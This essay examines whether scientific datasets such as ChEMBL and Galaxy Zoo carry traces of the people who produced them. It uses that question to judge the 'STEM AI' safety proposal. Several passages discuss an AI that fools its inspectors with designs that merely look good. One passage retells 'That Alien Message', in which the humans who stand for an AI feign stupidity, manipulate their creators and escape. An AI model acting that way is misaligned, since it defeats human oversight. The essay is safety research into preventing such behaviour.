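# Whether data about nature carries a model of the humans who produced it

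## The question and the terms it needs

Most of the best-known AI systems learn from things that people wrote, said or filmed, and so they learn a good deal about people. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, have proposed training powerful systems only on science and mathematics, so that they never learn how people think and are less able to deceive them. The proposal assumes that a system trained on a table of chemical measurements would learn about molecules and next to nothing about chemists. Evidence on that assumption comes from information theory, controlled experiments, statistical studies of databases and work on trained AI systems, much of it done for other purposes.

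### One entry in a drug database

ChEMBL is a public database of molecules and their measured biological effects. In 2020 it held more than 16 million activity values. *T001 · Compound data acquisition (ChEMBL)*, a programming tutorial by Leng, Junge and colleagues, downloads the entries for one human protein, the epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR), a common target of cancer drugs. The first entry, number 32260, gives the IC50 of a molecule labelled CHEMBL68920. IC50 is the concentration at which a substance cuts a biological process by half, in this case a reaction that the receptor carries out. The published figure is 0.041 micromolar, which the entry also lists in different units as 41 nanomolar.

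When this molecule is mixed with this protein under the conditions of this test, half the reaction stops at about 41 nanomolar. Nature fixed that value, but chemists chose the protein, the test and the molecule, which was one of an enormous number they could have made. Database staff chose the label. According to ChEMBL's *Assay and Activity Questions*, they also convert published units to standard ones, round the results, and file each test under a single type even where several would fit. The conversion is a substantial job because the 9,576 EGFR entries in the tutorial's download came with 23 different ways of writing the unit.

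Then there is the threshold. People who want to predict which molecules work usually want a yes or a no, so somebody has to decide how strong is strong enough. Albrecht, Gora and colleagues, in *T007 · Ligand-based screening*, a companion tutorial, first put the IC50 on a logarithmic scale:

pIC50 = 9 − log10(IC50 in nanomolar)

Higher values mean a more potent molecule. They count a molecule as active from 6.3 upwards, or roughly 500 nanomolar or less, and mention that other researchers use thresholds anywhere from 5 to 7. CHEMBL68920, at 41 nanomolar, scores 7.39 and is active under any of these thresholds. The next molecule in the download, CHEMBL69960, has an IC50 of 170 nanomolar and scores 6.77, so it is active with a threshold of 6.3 but not with a threshold of 7.

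Even the number depends partly on how people measured it. Landrum and Riniker (2024), in *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, collected cases in which ChEMBL had IC50 values for the same molecule and the same target from different tests. In 27 percent of the pairs, the two values differed by more than a factor of ten. When they compared only tests whose recorded details matched closely, 13 percent of the pairs still differed by that much. Some of the disagreement is ordinary laboratory noise and some comes from differences in method, but either way one cannot label each column of the entry "nature" or "people".

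The idea that data reflect the people who produced them is familiar in the philosophy of science. Leonelli (2015), in *What Counts as Scientific Data*, points out that although *data* is Latin for "what is given", data are made, and reflect the interests, location and instruments of the scientists who made them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), in its 2026 revision, quotes the philosopher Helen Longino as saying that even data in their original state carry researchers' selection and organisation. Philosophers mostly worried about whether such data can still test a theory fairly, whereas the worry about AI is how much a learner could find out about the researchers from the data they organised.

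### Where the line runs

In this report, "data about nature" means records whose subject is something other than human behaviour, such as measurements, curated scientific databases and formal proofs (proofs in a language that a computer can check). Data about what people do, such as conversation, fiction and the clicks that a website logs, falls outside this definition. The definition doesn't require data to be free of human influence, because people may help produce every record.

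Data about nature differs from data about people in its subject, which has little to do with format. *Making contact with observations* (Votsis 2010) discusses a 1988 paper in which the philosophers Jim Bogen and James Woodward separated data from phenomena, the stable and general features of the world that scientists try to explain. Their examples of data include bubble chamber photographs and reaction times from psychological experiments. Both can end up as a column of numbers, but only the reaction times are about people. A system has to model the speaker to predict the next line of a conversation, whereas predicting the next value in the chemical database ChEMBL mostly takes knowledge of chemistry. Knowing about chemists helps to a smaller degree, and the dispute is over how much.

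Three kinds of data are hard to place on either side of this line. One is the clinical record, which contains both data about nature, such as a patient's sodium level, and data about doctors, such as the hour at which one ordered the test. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and found that for 118 of 174 laboratory tests, the timing of the order predicted three-year survival more accurately than the result did.

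The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospitals draw routine blood in the early morning so that the results are ready for the ward round. A sample taken at an odd hour often means that someone was worried about the patient. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a 2026 study, notes that the pattern of missing tests may also encode clinical context. A clinical record therefore has to be sorted field by field.

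The human genome raises a different difficulty because its subject is human. But a DNA sequence is not behaviour, so it counts as data about nature. A system could learn from it how human bodies build proteins and how populations are related, but nothing directly about how anyone responds to an argument. If a collection pairs the sequences with questionnaires or psychiatric diagnoses, those additions are data about people.

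Scientific papers are a harder case, and probably the most important one in practice, because they contain so much of what scientists know. Authors report findings, but they also try to persuade. They argue that their problem is important, address referees' doubts in advance and decide how confident to sound. A system that learns to predict this prose is learning something about what convinces people. ChEMBL's curators in effect separate the findings from the persuasion when they copy a value such as 0.041 micromolar from an article without the argument around it. Below, such values count as data about nature, but the prose around them does not.

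### Human models and the STEM AI proposal

The term "human model" comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit AI safety group. Human values are hard to write down, so safety researchers often try to have a system learn them from evidence such as stated preferences, observed behaviour or approval. Kumar and Garrabrant call what the system learns a human model, and extend the term to models that imitate other parts of human thought or behaviour. They also distinguish what people would want on reflection from how people judge, which includes approving of whatever looks good in the time available. A human model captures how people judge, as in their example of a model that accurately predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome.

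They were writing mainly about models that designers put in on purpose. A wider definition is more useful for asking what scientific data reveals about people. Here, a human model is whatever a system has learned, whether or not anyone intended it, that lets it predict how people perceive, judge, choose or respond.

People might want an AI system without a model of humans mainly so that they can check its work. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a system that designs a mass transit network for a new city, and the design looks good to the people who inspect it. If the system has no information about what looks good to people, that is decent evidence that the design is good. If it has an accurate model of human judgement, the design may be good or may merely suit the inspectors, who will have trouble telling which. They state this in terms of mutual information, the average number of bits of information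 that one quantity provides about another. The higher the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them, the less independent the audit is. They also argue that the worst malfunctions from bugs seem more likely in a system that has information about human preferences, and that a good psychological model would make manipulation easier.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a training plan along these lines called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect what a network computes internally, to make sure that the model is not reasoning about anything beyond these problems. Hubinger hopes that such a model could not trick people nearly as much as one with complex models of human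 behaviour.

He acknowledges three limits. A model that considers only what is in its sandbox might still create other models that look beyond it. Restricting the system to technical problems could make it much less useful, although he thinks applications such as protein folding or nanotechnology might bring large enough benefits to compensate. The system also could not help align later AI systems with human aims, because that work requires thinking about humans.

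These caveats leave out the training data itself, and there I think the plan has a gap.

 

The sandbox limits a system to a subject matter, such as chemistry. If the chemistry data also carries facts about chemists, those facts are already inside the sandbox, and an inspector looking for thoughts about something other than chemistry could easily miss them. Kumar and Garrabrant did notice this problem, remarking that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer. They also judged a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world significantly less likely to form a human model than one trained on human text and video. Scientific records lie somewhere between these extremes.

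### How people get into the data

A producer is any person or group who chose, measured, labelled, named or published a record. A trace is a regularity in the data that comes from its producers and not from the thing recorded. For example, before comparing tests in ChEMBL, Landrum and Riniker removed every pair of values that differed by a factor of exactly 1,000. There is no chemical reason for that factor to be common. It appears when someone copies a value from an earlier paper and that person or another confuses micromolar with nanomolar.

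People leave traces in the data they produce in three ways. The first is selection, the choice of what to study, measure, keep or publish. The version of ChEMBL that Landrum and Riniker used has 343 IC50 tests for CDK2, an enzyme involved in cell division, and 2,020 for hERG, a channel in heart muscle cells. Drug developers test against hERG because a drug that blocks it can disturb the heartbeat, and *Comparability of Mixed IC50 Data* lists it among the proteins for which researchers build toxicity models from public data. A learner that saw only the counts could infer that people had some strong reason to keep testing against hERG, but not what the reason was.

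Annotation covers the labels, classes and comments that people add to a record. In the Galaxy Zoo project, volunteers looked at images of galaxies and recorded features including which way the spirals wind. Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, found 18,471 clearly classified anticlockwise spirals and 17,100 clockwise ones, a gap far too large to be chance. To test whether the excess came from the galaxies or the volunteers, they showed volunteers mirror images of a sample of the galaxies. A real anticlockwise excess would have become a clockwise one, but volunteers still recorded more anticlockwise spirals, so the excess came from the volunteers. Among galaxies that met the standard for a clear classification both before and after mirroring, 739 were anticlockwise and 739 were clockwise.

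Land and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was human vision or the layout of the website. Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding*, later traced the excess to how galaxies were selected for the sample, rather than to a bias in judging their direction. The volunteers' annotations had served to select the sample, because their labels determined which galaxies counted as clear spirals.

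A convention is a shared way of writing things down, such as units, names, file layout or rounding. *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* describes one used on Snapshot Serengeti, a website where volunteers identify animals in photographs from Tanzania. Volunteers record the exact number of animals up to ten, then choose "11–50" or "51+" for larger groups. The data therefore distinguish a herd of 9 from a herd of 10, but not a herd of 12 from a herd of 48. Ten is a natural cutoff for people who count in tens, but it has no basis in anything about wildebeest.

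### Detecting a trace and grading it

Researchers often look for a trace by training a classifier to detect it. A classifier is a program that assigns each item to one of a set of categories. Its training set is the examples it learns from, usually with the right answers attached. A held-out test measures how well it does on examples that the researchers kept out of training.

Albrecht and colleagues, for instance, trained a classifier on 3,708 molecules and held out 927. It recognised 90 percent of the active molecules in the held-out set and 77 percent of the inactive ones. To look for a trace, researchers have the classifier predict the laboratory, for example, instead of the activity, and compare its score with the score expected from guessing.

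A good held-out score does not prove that a classifier has learned any chemistry. Albrecht and colleagues split their molecules at random, which can put the same producers' work in both the training and test sets. If some habit of those producers correlates with activity, the classifier can raise its held-out score by using that habit as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in a dataset without being the cause the designers wanted the model to learn.

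A trace can also be very easy to detect and reveal almost nothing of interest. Each study in the sections below therefore gets a place on a scale of four grades, according to what the trace reveals:

1. that people were involved
2. which person or group was involved
3. what working habits or beliefs they had
4. how people in general can be influenced

The thousandfold errors in ChEMBL are grade 1, because they show little more than that people handled the numbers. Landrum and Riniker also found two odd clusters of values for one enzyme that came from 32 tests with the same corresponding author. A learner that could recognise that pattern would be at grade 2. The order times in hospital records are grade 3, because they reflect what doctors suspected and how wards run.

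Galaxy Zoo is harder to place, but grade 3 seems about right. The bias towards anticlockwise appeared across the volunteers as a whole, so it may reflect something about human vision in general, but knowing about it would do little to help anyone understand or influence a person. The grade also doesn't depend on accuracy. A classifier that always names the source laboratory correctly is still grade 2, while a rough rule about what makes people trust a claim would be grade 4 even if it often failed.

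## What theory says about how much a record reveals of its maker

Kumar and Garrabrant give only a short paragraph of *Thoughts on Human Models* to this problem with their own proposal. They write that even tasks that seem independent of people leak a little information about the human motivations behind them. Their transit network is an obvious example, since a system can hardly plan trains for people without learning something about passengers. They think abstract puzzles leak more when someone has tuned them to stand in for a human problem.

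Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, came to a similar view in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). Developers who train a system to answer questions may want honest answers, but the system might learn to predict what a person would say instead, because that also scores well. It couldn't do this if it knew nothing about people. Christiano thinks that in practice some leakage of information about people "seems inevitable", because anyone who studies the things people make can learn how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. He adds that moderate leakage might be fine, though he would be uncomfortable depending on it.

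Neither post gives an amount. "A little" could mean a dozen bits or a billion, and the bits could be about who rounds to whole numbers or about what deceives people. Information theory is much more helpful for working out how many bits there are than what they are about.

### The claim in bits

Let H stand for facts about people, N for facts about nature and D for the data. The quantity of interest is

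I(H;D|N)

which is the mutual information between H and D given N. Take someone who already knows N, and measure how uncertain they are about H. Then hand them the data and measure again. I(H;D|N) is the average drop in their uncertainty, in bits.

A record reveals nothing about its maker only if, given the same facts about nature, every kind of maker would have been equally likely to produce it. ChEMBL doesn't meet this condition, because nature doesn't determine which molecules chemists choose to make. The weakest form of the leakage claim, that a record reveals something about its maker, is therefore close to trivially true for any data that people helped choose.

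The "given N" is there because nature is itself evidence about people. An analysis of the air is evidence of what humans breathe, but it would be the same evidence if a machine had done the analysis, so that evidence is not a trace of the analyst.

Knowing about nature can also help a reader learn about the people who recorded it. For example, a technician might log the position of a switch that is on half the time. Half of all technicians write down what they see, and the other half reverse every reading. The log alone carries zero bits about which kind of technician wrote it, because it is half "on" either way. A reader who knows the true positions can tell from a single entry, and so gains one bit. Whenever H and N are independent, I(H;D|N) is at least as large as I(H;D), and it can be much larger. Similarly, a reader with a good idea of a molecule's true potency can immediately spot a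 thousandfold error in ChEMBL.

This is awkward for STEM AI because a system that gets better at science also gets better at detecting where the records depart from nature, and many of those departures come from people.

### What training can add

Training turns the data into weights, the numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned. Call them W. If W depends on people only through D, the data-processing inequality applies:

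I(H;W) ≤ I(H;D)

Someone who already has D learns nothing more about people from W, so D and W together contain exactly as much information about people as D alone. W alone can't contain more than the two together. The weights therefore cannot contain more information about people than the data did, whatever the training method. The same holds when both amounts are conditioned on N.

However, the condition requires that the training process use only D and things unrelated to people, such as random numbers. In practice, developers add information that was never in D when they choose the architecture, decide when to stop training, and pick which trained version to keep. They often add more by asking people to rate the outputs.

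Some of these openings let in little information. Picking one of eight finished versions adds at most three bits, since log2(8) = 3. But a million yes-or-no ratings could add up to a million bits about what people approve of, which is what a STEM AI most needs to avoid learning. Christiano makes the related point that training his question-answering system to answer questions already supplies enough information to infer how people picture the world.

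Kumar and Garrabrant describe a slower route, which they call outer-loop optimisation. Inspectors reject designs that look wrong, and developers debug the system that produced them. Over many rounds, this process comes to favour versions whose faults the inspectors miss. They consider this pressure weaker than the pressure within a system that models people while it works. Counting bits supports this view, at least when there are few rounds and each ends in a simple accept or reject, because each decision then carries at most one bit of information about the inspectors.

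### Bits that a learner can use

Mutual information between two things doesn't depend on how hard it is to infer one from the other. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but are of no use to a reader who can't break the cipher. The paper therefore counts as information only what a limited family of models can use to make better predictions.

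*Data Checklist* (2024) describes how researchers estimate how much information a model can use to predict a target. They train models to predict the target as well as possible, then measure the remaining uncertainty on held-out data. Suppose ten laboratories contributed equally to a database. Without the record, there are about 3.3 bits of uncertainty about which laboratory produced it. If a model given the record reduces that to 2.3 bits on held-out examples, that kind of model can get about one bit of information about the laboratory from the record.

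Usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, because processing data can make more of its information usable. Decrypting a message does this without adding any information. Cleaning up a database could have a similar effect. When curators convert 23 ways of writing a unit into one, they delete a trace of who wrote what, but they also make the numbers comparable, which makes the contributors' other habits easier to find.

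*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes another measure, which covers the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn and excludes whatever looks random to that observer. One of the paper's examples of what to exclude is the output of a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short starting value called a seed into random-looking numbers.

Suppose a chemist shuffles the order of fifty tests with a pseudorandom number generator and types in her birthday as the seed. The order of the tests encodes her birthday, although an ordinary statistical model would treat the order as noise. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so anyone who knows the generator and thinks of trying them all will find the right one. If she had used a long random seed, there would be too many possibilities to search.

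The experiments on traces can therefore show only the minimum that a record reveals about its makers. Even when one kind of classifier finds no trace, a stronger system might find one.

### Two chemists and one pH

Even a small amount of data can be strong evidence of who produced it. Suppose two chemists run the same reaction and choose its pH, a measure of acidity. Ana picks pH 8 in 90 percent of her trials. Ben picks evenly among nine values, so he uses pH 8 in one trial out of nine. These numbers are invented, and measurements on real chemists come later.

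A single record at pH 8 is then 0.9 ÷ (1/9) = 8.1 times as likely to come from Ana as from Ben. If each trial is a separate choice, the factors multiply, so three such records favour Ana by 8.1³, or about 531 to 1. The same calculation can identify Ana among a thousand chemists if the other 999 all choose as Ben does, although it takes a few more records.

| Records, all at pH 8 | Odds for Ana over Ben | Chance it is Ana, if Ben is the only alternative | Chance it is Ana, among 1,000 chemists |
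|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 to 1 | 89% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 66 to 1 | 98.5% | 6% |
| 3 | 531 to 1 | 99.8% | 35% |
| 5 | 34,868 to 1 | more than 99.9% | 97% |

Some records will be at a pH other than 8. If Ana spreads her remaining trials evenly over the other eight values, a record at pH 6 favours Ben by almost 9 to 1 and cancels the evidence from one record at pH 8. Averaged over the records either might produce, each record gives about half a bit of information about who made it, and telling two equally likely people apart takes one bit.

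A learner can recognize Ana from her choice of pH without knowing the reaction's outcome or understanding any chemistry. But the chemistry affects how much that choice reveals. If the reaction fails at every pH except 8, Ben will use pH 8 too, and the odds drop to 1 to 1.

Ana may prefer pH 8 because her supervisor always used it, because there is a large bottle of pH 8 buffer on the shelf above her bench, or because she believes the reaction works best there. If imitation, convenience and belief would each lead her to pH 8 in 90 percent of trials, each record is equally likely under all three, and the odds between them stay at 1 to 1 even after a million records. On the four-grade scale, her records reach grade 2 within a few entries but get stuck partway into grade 3, because they show her habit but not the reason for it.

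### Why motives are hard to recover

More varied records would help in Ana's case. If the bottle runs out and she orders another at pH 8, convenience looks like a less likely explanation. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that part of the problem remains no matter how much we observe.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores how much the person wants each outcome, and the planner turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, meaning what the person does in each situation. They generously assume that the observer knows the entire policy, without gaps or noise. Even so, for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from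 that reward function. Ana might want high yields and plan well, or want low yields and plan exactly backwards, and every record would be the same in both cases.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out backwards Ana, even though she seems absurd. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning a program for sensible Ana into one for backwards Ana only requires flipping two signs, which adds almost nothing to its length. Other bad explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. One is that Ana wants nothing and simply acts as she does. Another is that at every moment she wants precisely what she is doing, and so never makes a mistake.

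A realistic account would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann expect such an account to be longer than the bad ones, but they argue for this informally and call it a conjecture. The formal results also require a reasonable programming language, because a language could be designed to express the true explanation in a single character.

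To get further, an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. No amount of observed behaviour can supply them. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree on them.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem limits what an observer can learn about a person's motives, but it offers little reassurance because it assumes the observer can already predict everything the person will do. To get a flawed design past an inspector, a system has to predict what the inspector will approve, and it can do that without knowing the inspector's underlying motives. If Ana is safe from a system that has read her records, it is because they cover only one of the thousands of decisions she makes. Imitation, convenience and belief all lead to the same pH on a normal day, but to different choices on the day a new paper recommends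 pH 6. A system that has seen only normal days has little basis for predicting what she will do on that one.

A learner can also get around the theorem if it knows some of the motives. On the podcast AXRP (2020), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described a learner that sees people act in many tasks and is told what they wanted in, say, half of them. From those tasks it can work out how people plan, including their biases, and then infer what they wanted in the rest. This requires people to plan in the same way across tasks, and Shah called the version with known rewards unrealistic, though useful for intuition. Scientific records may suit this approach better than most behaviour, because the aim is often plain. A chemist optimising a reaction usually wants more product. A learner that assumes this could treat her departures from the best conditions as evidence about her habits and mistakes.

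### What an unbroken vase gives away

In their discussion of leakage, Kumar and Garrabrant point to *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), in which Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked what a robot could learn about a person without ever seeing the person act. Their example is a room with a vase in the middle. Alice, who lives there, tells the robot to go to the purple door and forgets to mention the vase. She has been walking around the room, and would probably have broken the vase by now if she hadn't been careful. The vase is intact, so she probably cares about it.

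Their algorithm turns this into a calculation. For each candidate reward function θ, it considers every path that Alice could have taken before the robot arrived, and adds up the probabilities of those that end in the state the robot finds, s0:

p(s0|θ) = sum of p(path|θ) over all paths that end in s0

It then looks for the θ that makes s0 most likely.

Shah and colleagues tried this in small simulated grid worlds. The robot went around the vase but straight over a carpet, since nothing about the room suggested that Alice avoided carpets. In another world, it found two apples in a basket near some trees and began picking apples without being given a task. In a third, one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was running. The robot correctly inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but it also inferred that she disliked batteries, because the evidence barely distinguished the two.

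The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route that Alice would sensibly have taken. That vase would have been intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing from it and broke it. A preference shows up in the state of the world only where somebody has had to act on it, so the algorithm would also fail to infer that people want oxygen in the air, which is there without anyone's effort.

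Shah and colleagues get these results, which appear to conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, by making assumptions, some of which they describe as unrealistic. They give the robot an exact model of how its world works, a list of features that Alice might care about, such as broken vases and apples in baskets, and a rough idea of where she started and how long she has been active. They also have the robot assume that Alice is noisily rational, meaning that she usually picks the better option and errs mostly when the options are close. This last assumption, which is the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs, rules out an Alice who loves broken vases and plans backwards.

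The 2,020 tests against hERG in ChEMBL are a little like the intact vase, because somebody must have cared about hERG to run them. To infer more this way, a learner would need to know how the database would have grown if chemists had cared about something else, which depends on which tests are cheap, who pays for them and what journals will publish. Shah and colleagues could give their robot the rules of its grid world, but how a database grows depends largely on people, so a system that has studied only chemistry would have to guess the rules.

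### How far a very strong reasoner could get

Perhaps a sufficiently intelligent system would guess them. The best-known argument for this is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with commentary by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth, and each change is one bit. The pattern stops after a month and a half, or 4,194,304 bits, and starts again ten years later.

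By then scientists have narrowed their explanations to two. The second transmission supports the explanation that the message is an image of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the scientists use a third to work out much of that world's physics. Much later they see creatures with tentacles who are trying to teach them the word for "rock". Humanity infers that its universe is a simulation on the creatures' computers. It works out their psychology, pretends to be stupid, persuades them to give it access to their internet and eventually escapes. The humans stand for an AI and the creatures for its developers.

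Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that human science learns far less from each bit of data than is theoretically possible. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. He claims that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

This is hard to dispute as a point about quantity. Thirty-three yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one person among eight billion, and ChEMBL has millions of values. A shortage of bits would therefore be a poor basis for the safety of STEM AI.

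But Yudkowsky also says that a bit carries no information about something if the two have zero correlation across the worlds the observer considers probable. One reader replied that a video of a falling rock therefore couldn't reveal human psychology, since many alien species might equally well have filmed it. Another doubted that the correlation was exactly zero, because the laws of physics constrain what kinds of mind can exist, but agreed that manipulating people would take more direct data, such as their answers to questions.

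The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, analysed the apple example in detail. The first frames carry a lot of information, and a strong reasoner might soon infer from them that objects exist in three dimensions and that the apple is accelerating. Later frames soon add little, because frame 2,001 is almost entirely predictable from the 2,000 before it. Better reasoning also cannot replace a missing measurement. The gravitational pull between two apples half a metre apart is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze, so a webcam cannot detect it. Henry Cavendish needed a purpose-built apparatus, shielded from draughts, to measure this kind of force.

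titotal then admits to a trick. The pictures of an apple and some grass that accompany the argument are computer-generated, and the programs behind them contain no theory of gravity for anyone to deduce. Whatever those images could teach an ideal reasoner, much of it would be about the people who made them and their software.

Even a genuine video of an apple reveals something about humans. As a contributor to *Challenge a much more alien message* points out, most media formats are only just good enough to fool human senses. Compression discards detail that people wouldn't notice, and colour images reduce light to three numbers per pixel, which is enough because human eyes have three types of colour receptor. The file is thus weak evidence about why apples fall and rather good evidence about human eyesight. By the definition used here, information about eyesight is part of a human model because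 it helps to predict what people perceive, although predicting what persuades them would take much more.

Readers of the story eventually tested a small version of it. *Contest an alien message* (2022) presented a file with no explanation and gave participants two weeks to work out how its author had generated it. According to *Alien message contest solution*, they took two days to find the answer, a short program that repeatedly transformed a list of numbers.

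The solvers got far on little data because they already knew how people store numbers, so their success is weaker support for Yudkowsky than it seems. One solver wrote that reading the file as 64-bit floating-point numbers, a standard computer format, had saved a lot of time, and another participant was disappointed that the encoding was so ordinary. A system trained on scientific files would also know how people store numbers, but it would have no similar head start on how people react to flattery or a threat. The evolutionary psychologists in Yudkowsky's story had spent their lives among other minds before they tried to guess at the aliens'.

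### There is only one humanity

A comment under *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* raises a doubt about whether I(H;D|N) exists. The discussion so far has treated it as a number that could be measured with enough effort.

The comment follows a suggestion that developers could build a system that forgets what it learns about a subject X. One way is to train a second model, an adversary, to extract X from the first model's internal states, and to train the first model until the adversary fails. That makes sense if X is something like a password, which the adversary doesn't already have and which developers can change from run to run. But they can't change what humans are like, or repeat the training in worlds with different humans. An adversary trained on questions about people may learn the answers itself, in which case its success shows nothing about the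 first model. If developers cut the adversary's training short to prevent this, the first model may easily keep X in a form the adversary can't extract.

The formula for mutual information has the same difficulty because it requires a probability distribution over H. If H is "what humans are like" and only one value ever occurs, there is no uncertainty about H to reduce. The mutual information is then zero for any data, even a library of psychology textbooks, which plainly does contain information about what humans are like.

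One solution is to treat the probabilities as an observer's beliefs, as Yudkowsky does when he refers to the worlds an observer imagines. The number is then defined, but it depends on the observer. A reasoner that considers a billion kinds of mind possible has more to learn from the same records than one that considers ten. Weighting the possibilities by simplicity is less objective than it looks, because it again requires choosing a programming language, a choice Armstrong and Mindermann also had to deal with.

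A more practical solution is to let H be something that varies. Since there are thousands of laboratories but only one humanity, researchers can ask how well a record identifies the laboratory that produced it. They can hold nature roughly fixed by comparing records of the same molecule tested against the same target, such as the pairs that Landrum and Riniker collected. This gives a well-defined number of bits, based on an uncontroversial distribution. If they also know something about how each laboratory works, they can ask how well the records predict that, which takes them from grade 2 to grade 3.

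It doesn't take them to grade 4. A trait that everyone shares doesn't differ between laboratories, so it contributes nothing to the measurement. If every wildlife project counted animals exactly up to ten and then switched to ranges, as Snapshot Serengeti does, the cutoff would carry zero bits about which project a record came from, even though it would still result from how people count. How people in general can be influenced depends mostly on shared traits, so this method works best for the grades that matter least to safety.

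Varying the amount of human involvement gets a little closer. Researchers could run two sets of experiments on the same reaction, one with conditions chosen by chemists and one with conditions drawn at random. They could then train two otherwise identical systems, one on each set, and compare how well they predict human judgements that neither has seen. Any reliable difference would come from the chemists' choices, and researchers could measure it without imagining a second humanity. The comparison would still miss human traces common to both sets, such as the units and the decision to study that reaction.

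## Controlled experiments on human choices and labels

Chemists choose reagents partly because the reagents work, so a database of reactions reflects both the chemists' preferences and the chemistry itself. The best way to separate the two is to vary the human part, keep nature the same and see which patterns change. If a random number generator chooses the reagents instead, any pattern that disappears came from the chemists. Researchers have done this in one experiment on chemists' choice of reactions and another on volunteers' labels for galaxies.

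### Popular and unpopular amines

In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) studied amine-templated metal oxides. These are crystals in which a metal oxide forms around an amine, an organic molecule that contains nitrogen. Chemists make them by heating the ingredients with water in a sealed vessel. Different amines give crystals with different structures and uses, so one would expect chemists to try as many as they can.

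Published structures, by contrast, mostly contain a small set of popular amines. Publishers require authors to deposit new crystal structures in the Cambridge Structural Database, where Jia and colleagues counted 5,010 structures of this type containing 415 different amines. Of these amines, 70 (17 percent) appear in 3,947 of the structures (79 percent), an average of 56 structures each. The other 345 share the remaining 1,063 structures, an average of 3 each.

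The researchers also had notebooks from their own laboratory, in which three students had recorded 557 attempts over three years to make vanadium borates, a related family of crystals. Nearly all the attempts were at pH 8, the value in the published recipe, so Ana, the invented chemist who picks pH 8 in 90 percent of her trials, is fairly realistic.

Chemists might use the popular amines because they are cheaper, easier to buy or better at forming crystals, rather than out of habit. To check, Jia and colleagues picked 55 amines, of which 27 were popular, 16 were unpopular and 12 did not appear in the database. Suppliers sold all 55 in 5-gram quantities, and prices did not differ significantly between the groups. The technique was more than fifty years old and posed no special difficulty with any of them.

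The remaining explanation was chemistry. To test it, the researchers planned ten reactions for each amine, choosing the pH and the amount of amine at random, and reported 548 reactions. The students who scored the results did not know which amines were popular. A reaction counted as a success if it produced single crystals larger than about 0.01 millimetres, roughly the size needed for X-ray analysis.

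Of the 27 popular amines, 17 succeeded at least once (63 percent), compared with 21 of the 28 others (75 percent). A gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in four. With so few amines, the experiment can't rule out a modest advantage for the popular ones, perhaps ten percentage points, but that would not explain an eighteenfold difference in the number of published structures.

The argument has two larger gaps. All the random reactions were attempts to make vanadium borates, but the popularity counts cover all metal oxides, so an amine that does poorly here may be popular because it works well for other oxides. And since all 55 amines were easy to buy, the experiment provides little evidence about whether some of the others in the database are rare because they are hard to get.

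The random reactions also help show which choices in the students' notebooks had a chemical basis and which were habit. Reactions at higher pH succeeded more often, so the preference for pH 8 had some basis, though reactions worked over a wide pH range. The amount of amine made little difference, but the students had kept to small amounts close to the published recipe, which looks much more like pure habit.

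### How many bits the preference is worth

The amine counts allow a rough estimate of the size of the trace. Suppose that chemists had no favourites and that each of the 415 amines was equally likely to appear in any record. The 70 popular amines would then account for 17 percent of the records instead of 79 percent, and the others for 83 percent instead of 21 percent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, gives the average evidence per record against the even spread:

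0.79 × log2(0.79 ÷ 0.17) + 0.21 × log2(0.21 ÷ 0.83) ≈ 1.33 bits

Each record therefore multiplies the odds against an even spread by about 2.5 on average, and ten records bring them to roughly 10,000 to 1. Over 5,010 records the total is about 6,700 bits. (The paper's methods section counts 4,152 structures after exclusions, which would make it about 5,500.)

The even spread is a strong assumption. There is no reason to expect 415 amines to be equally useful, so some of the 6,700 bits reflect chemistry rather than chemists' choices. The random reactions suggest that this share is small, at least for vanadium borates. Sorting the amines into only two groups makes the estimate too low, because it ignores preferences within the popular group. Choosing the top 70 after seeing the counts makes it slightly too high. Under a perfectly even spread, the top 70 would still get about a quarter of the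 records by chance, and the same formula would give less than 0.05 bits per record.

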